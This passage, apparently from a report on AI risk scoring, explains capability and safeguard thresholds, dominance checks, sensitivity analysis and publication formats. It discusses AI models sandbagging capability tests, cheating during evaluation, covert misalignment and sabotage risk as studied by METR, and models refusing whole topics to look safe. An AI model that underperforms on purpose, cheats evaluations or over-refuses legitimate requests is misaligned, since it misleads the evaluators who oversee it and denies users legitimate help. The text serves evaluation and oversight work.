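The jump in required safeguards at a threshold gives developers a reason to keep a model's score just below it. Under the one-step rule, a model that scores 0.69 needs no safeguards and one that scores 0.70 needs s = 0.95, so a developer might save a lot of work by testing with weaker scaffolding. Adding more steps makes each jump smaller, but it also makes the levels harder to tell apart. With a standard error of 0.05, a model in the middle of a level is misclassified about 5% of the time if the levels are 0.2 wide, and about 32% of the time if they are 0.1 wide.

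Some jumps in required safeguards are reasonable because the safeguards can't be adopted gradually. A developer either runs a classifier on every request or doesn't, and securing weights against a government's hackers requires a different kind of data centre. An abrupt requirement also gives staff a clear task and a deadline. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident and the early evidence about Astra. It would be difficult to derive that decision from a score that had risen from, say, 0.41 to 0.46.

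Developers can also move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, as critics say Anthropic did by dropping its commitment to pause. Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Still, moving a threshold visibly changes a published document, whereas a small change to a weight or a scale can have the same effect without anyone noticing. Some moves are also justified, because new evidence may show that a capability is less dangerous than people feared. A developer that moves a threshold should therefore test its latest model against both the old and new thresholds and publish both results. Thresholds that outsiders set, such as the common floor for safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, are harder for any one company to move.

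The loss of trend information is harder to repair. If a developer's successive models have capability scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.68, the one-step rule gives all three the same verdict, even though the last is close to the 0.70 threshold for much stronger safeguards. Publishing each model's distance from the threshold (0.20, 0.10 and 0.02) would show the trend. But comparing distances, unlike giving verdicts, requires a scale on which a difference of 0.10 means the same thing everywhere.

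Safeguards take time to build, so an estimate of when a model will cross a threshold is often more useful to a developer than a measure of how far away the threshold is. The hacking scores that Axios reported rose by 49 points in three months. At that pace, a developer who tested once a quarter and acted only after a model crossed the threshold could find the model already far past it, with the required safeguards still months from completion.

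## Checking the score and deciding how to report it

A builder can start checking a score with pairs of models whose order doesn't depend on the formula. One model dominates another if it is more capable and its safeguards are no better, or if it is equally capable and its safeguards are weaker. Any formula that rises with capability (c) and falls with safeguard strength (s) has to rate the dominating model at least as risky.

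### Pairs that no formula can reverse

D (0.9, 0.1) is at least as risky as each of the other three models on both measurements, so the builder can use it as a quick test for mistakes. If a score rates D as safer than any of the others, the formula or its inputs contain an error, such as a safeguard score that nobody reversed.

None of A, B and C dominates another, because the more capable models also have stronger safeguards. Most disputes over frontier models involve pairs like these. Developers' own frameworks require stronger safeguards as capability grows, and a company that can afford to train a leading model can usually afford to protect it. People also have little to argue about when one model is more capable and has weaker safeguards, so they tend to debate pairs in which the more capable model has stronger safeguards.

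Safeguards don't always improve as capability increases. Concordia AI found in 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. If two models have equal safety scores, no sensible formula would rate the more capable one as safer.

Dominance can settle many comparisons when results are closely related. Emmerson and colleagues publish safety scores for nine companies in four categories of risk, which makes 36 pairs of companies. In 31 of them, one company does at least as well as the other in every category, so any reasonable way of combining the four scores ranks the two companies in the same order. If the categories were unrelated, we would expect this in only four or five pairs. OpenAI and xAI are one of the five exceptions, because xAI scores higher on cyber offence and OpenAI scores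 higher on everything else.

Adding capability as a fifth measurement would reduce this agreement. Anthropic has the highest safety score in all four categories, but some formulas would no longer rank it ahead of a company with less capable models.

Small errors can also create or destroy dominance. D and C both have a safeguard score of 0.1. If testers measured D's safeguard score as 0.11, D would no longer dominate C, although its product c(1 − s) would still be almost nine times C's. A builder should therefore treat scores as equal when they differ by less than the measurement error.

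### Recomputing the score under other choices

For the remaining pairs, the builder has to find out how much the order depends on choices that someone else might have made differently. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola applied a method for this to composite indicators in 2005, and the OECD handbook works through it in detail. It combines uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the ranks vary, with sensitivity analysis, which traces the variation to particular choices. The steps are:

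1. List the choices that are open to doubt, such as the formula, the weights, the scales, the tests included and the measured values.
2. Give each option a probability.
3. Pick one option for every choice at random, compute all the scores and record each model's rank.
4. Repeat this many times, then report each model's median rank and the range that contains 90% of its ranks.
5. Calculate how much of the variation in rank comes from each choice.

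The last step uses a ratio of variances:

share due to a choice = variance of the average rank across its options / total variance of the rank

To calculate the numerator, the builder holds one choice at each of its options in turn and averages the rank over everything else. If the average barely changes from one option to the next, the choice has little effect by itself. The shares usually add up to less than 100% because some choices matter only in combination, which is why the method varies everything at once instead of changing one choice at a time.

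The handbook's example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. With equal weights, South Korea ranks 5th under an arithmetic mean, 9th under Munda and Nardo's pairwise method and 16th under a geometric mean. When the analysts varied all the choices together, countries moved by almost three places on average from their original ranks. On its own, the choice of formula explained 25% of the variation in that average shift, dropping an indicator 15%, the weighting method 4% and the rescaling method none.

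The ranking was much steadier once the analysts fixed the formula as a weighted sum. The handbook concludes that a robust index is highly unlikely if its builders disagree about the formula. Its finding about rescaling probably doesn't apply to AI scores, because the methods tested all keep the relative distances between values. Replacing c with c² changes those distances and can reverse a ranking.

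The four invented models are simple enough that we can check every combination of scoring choices instead of sampling at random. The formula can be the weighted mean of c and 1 − s, their weighted product, or the weighted geometric mean of 1 − c and s that EuroSafeAI uses. Capability can have a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and can be measured as either c or c². These choices give 18 versions of the score.

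| Model | Range of ranks (1 is riskiest) | Versions in which it is the riskiest of A, B and C | Versions in which it is the safest of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.9) | 2 to 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B (0.5, 0.5) | 2 to 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C (0.1, 0.1) | 2 to 4 | 6 | 6 |
| D (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | – | – |

The columns don't add up to 18 because some versions produce ties. D is always the riskiest. A, B and C can each come second or last, and each has a median rank of 3, so any order among them in a league table would mostly reflect the builder's choices.

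The analysis also shows which choices to settle first. A's average rank is 4.0, 2.9 and 2.0 at the three weights. The variance of those averages is 0.67 and the total variance of A's rank is 0.71, so the weight explains 94% of it. The weight also explains 66% of the variation in C's rank but only 6% of B's, where the formula matters most and explains 45%. The weight therefore mostly determines whether A or C is riskier, while the formula has more influence on whether B, the model between them, is worse than both or better than both.

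A builder doesn't have to keep all 18 versions. If the score is for misuse, and harm requires both a capable model and a safeguard failure, the plain product is the natural choice and the only remaining uncertainty is measurement error. If each input has an independent standard error of 0.05, B comes second in about 99% of draws, but A and C are equally likely to come third, so their order remains unsettled.

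The same calculation can test a release decision, for which ranks are not much use. If the highest acceptable product is 0.10, A passes with 0.09, but with these measurement errors its product exceeds the limit in 41% of draws.

A builder can widen the range of ranks by including formulas that nobody would defend, or narrow it by leaving out inconvenient ones. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, warn that people can use such subjective choices to manipulate the results. The builder should therefore publish the list of options tested along with the range.

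Changing the tests can affect a ranking more than changing the formula. EuroSafeAI's grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combines two benchmarks. HarmBench uses direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and SOSBench uses requests specific enough to be of practical use. The arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum of the two scores all give the same ranking of the nine companies, with Anthropic first and Google fifth. On HarmBench alone, Google is first and Anthropic fifth.

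That reversal is less serious than it looks, because the top five companies all score between 94 and 97 on HarmBench and their order there depends on tiny differences. On SOSBench, by contrast, Anthropic scores 77 and Google 25. A range of ranks would make both companies' positions look very uncertain, so the builder should also report the gaps between scores.

### What each formula rewards

Developers respond to a score if customers, journalists or regulators use it, so the score's builder should check each formula for the easiest way to improve the score without making the model safer. A developer could understate capability, for example by testing the model with poor scaffolding, or overstate the safeguards by testing them only against weak attacks.

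The table compares what model A's developer would gain by understating c by 0.1 with what it would gain by actually cutting the safeguard failure rate from 10% to 5%. A lower score is better in the first four rows, and a higher score is better in the fifth.

| Rule | A's score now | If c is understated by 0.1 | If failures really halve | Cheapest way to improve the score without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
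| Mean of c and 1 − s | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | Underperform on capability tests |
| Product c(1 − s) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.045 | Test safeguards against weak attacks |
| Larger of c and 1 − s | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Underperform on capability tests |
| Smaller of c and 1 − s | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Test safeguards against weak attacks |
| Geometric mean of 1 − c and s | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.31 | Underperform on capability tests |
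| c of 0.7 or more requires s of 0.95 | fail | fail | pass | Use weak attacks, or get c below 0.7 |

Understating capability gains A's developer twice as much as halving the failures under the mean, and about 15 times as much under the geometric mean of the safety scores. Under the product, halving the failures gains more than four times as much as understating capability, which is a good reason to prefer the product for a highly capable model. But a developer who tests with weak attacks and finds only half of the failures gets the same score as one who really halves them.

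Combining several tests into one safeguard score creates further openings, since an average rewards adding easy tests and a minimum rewards running fewer.

A low capability score can also result from sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how the organisation checked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can raise a capability score.

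OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A builder who relies on a developer's own value of c should ask for similar evidence.

The easiest way to improve a safeguard score is often to make the model refuse whole topics. Emmerson and colleagues note that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence. Their dashboard includes a test of whether models answer legitimate security questions, but the result doesn't count towards the grade.

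Anthropic has the best cyber offence score of the nine companies, 73, and the worst score for answering legitimate security questions, 55. Mistral is at the other end of both lists, with 10 and 99. Across all nine companies, the two rankings are almost opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.9.

A cautious model will refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests, so this isn't evidence that anyone is gaming the index. But some of the better cyber offence scores may come from a general reluctance to discuss hacking, which stops people who ask plainly but may not stop someone with a jailbreak. Refusals of harmless requests don't belong in the risk score, but publishing them next to it lets readers see when a developer has achieved a good score by making the model less useful.

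### Why a low score is low

A and C both have a product of 0.09. A's is low because its safeguards nearly always hold, and C's is low because the model can do little harm. Readers need to know which reason applies, as a recent assessment of a real developer shows.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of the company's models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. That conclusion rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A single rating of "low" does not show these differences in confidence.

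In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

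The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change their conclusions during the company's review.

On this reading, Anthropic's models were closer to C than to A for this risk, which affects what to watch for next. A's score could jump if someone published a new jailbreak, while C's could jump with the next model even if the safeguards stayed the same. If C's successor had a capability score of 0.5 and the same weak safeguards, its product would be 0.45, five times C's. The rise could be even steeper for loss of control, because greater capability can also weaken the safeguards.

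METR had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models had limited capabilities.

In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The three reviews cover different risks and the reviewers had different levels of access, so the results don't form a proper trend. Still, recording all three only as "low" would leave out the last finding, which suggests that limited capability may not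 keep the risk low for much longer.

A few words can convey information that a single score leaves out. In one heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR questioned the method but agreed the risk was low.

### Ways to publish the result

The builder can publish the same measurements in several ways. The table shows what readers would learn about A and C from each. The range assumes a standard error of 0.05 in each input, and the last row uses EuroSafeAI's formula, where a higher score means lower risk.

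| Format | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| One number, c(1 − s) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A number with a 90% range | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |
| The pair (c, s) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| A plot of undominated models only | absent, because D dominates it | absent, because D dominates it |
| A dashboard with adjustable weights | 90 down to 10 as capability counts for more | 10 up to 90 as capability counts for more |

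A single number is the easiest to quote. Nardo and colleagues write that people find it easier to interpret than a trend across many separate indicators, and that it helps hold governments to account. They also warn that people may draw simplistic conclusions from it if they use it without the underlying indicators, and they recommend treating it as a starting point for discussion.

A range shows how precise the score is, but here A and C have the same score and the same range. A range for measurement error also leaves out uncertainty about the formula. If the builder has tested other formulas, the report should separately give the range of ranks they produce, because a reader who sees "0.02 to 0.16" will probably assume it covers all the uncertainty.

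The pair (c, s) distinguishes A from C with only one extra number. But it doesn't rank them, and readers have to remember that a high c is bad and a high s is good. They don't have to remember this if the report labels c "capability" and replaces s with 1 − s, labelled "safeguard failures", because higher is then worse for both.

A plot shows more models at once. Concordia AI's Risk Pareto Frontier marks the undominated ones, and in 2025 most of these were reasoning models. But whether a model is on the frontier depends on which other models are included. If D's developer withdrew it, A, B and C would all become undominated even though they hadn't changed.

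Ties also affect which models are on the frontier. Concordia AI removes a model only if another is worse on both measurements. D equals A on capability and C on safeguards, so all three stay on the frontier. If testers then measured D's capability at 0.91, A would drop off. A plot that shows every model with its measurement error, and marks the frontier on top, is less sensitive to such chance differences.

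Adjustable weights let readers apply their own view of how much capability should count, and they make the builder's assumptions visible. They also let people pick the weights that give the answer they want. On EuroSafeAI's slider, A, B and C are each the safest of the three at some settings, so each developer could truthfully say that its model comes out best. A dashboard could limit this by showing, next to each model, the share of settings at which it ranks safest.

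Emmerson and colleagues tested how people understood their dashboard. They asked 21 volunteers to explore it without guidance and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many volunteers gave a 4 or 5.

| Statement, in short | People out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I know whether higher is better or worse | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the average or the worst case | 17 |
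| I understand how changing the capability weight affects the ranking | 16 |
| The dashboard encourages me to try other reasonable settings | 15 |
| I understand how the choice of average or worst case can change what a ranking means | 14 |
| I can distinguish missing measurements from poor results | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score is not enough to call an organisation safe | 12 |
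| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

At least 10 of the 21 people said they understood what the score represents but did not say they understood what it doesn't represent. These readers are the most likely to take a good grade as proof that a model is safe. The controls seem to have worked reasonably well, since 15 people felt encouraged to try other settings, but they did much less to explain the limits of the evidence.

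The study is small, and the researchers recruited whoever was convenient. Even in a random sample, a result of 10 of the 21 people would be compatible with a true share of about 28% to 68% of all users. The researchers also asked what people believed they understood without checking whether they were right. A better test would show people two models with the same score, such as A and C, and ask which one a new jailbreak would make more dangerous.
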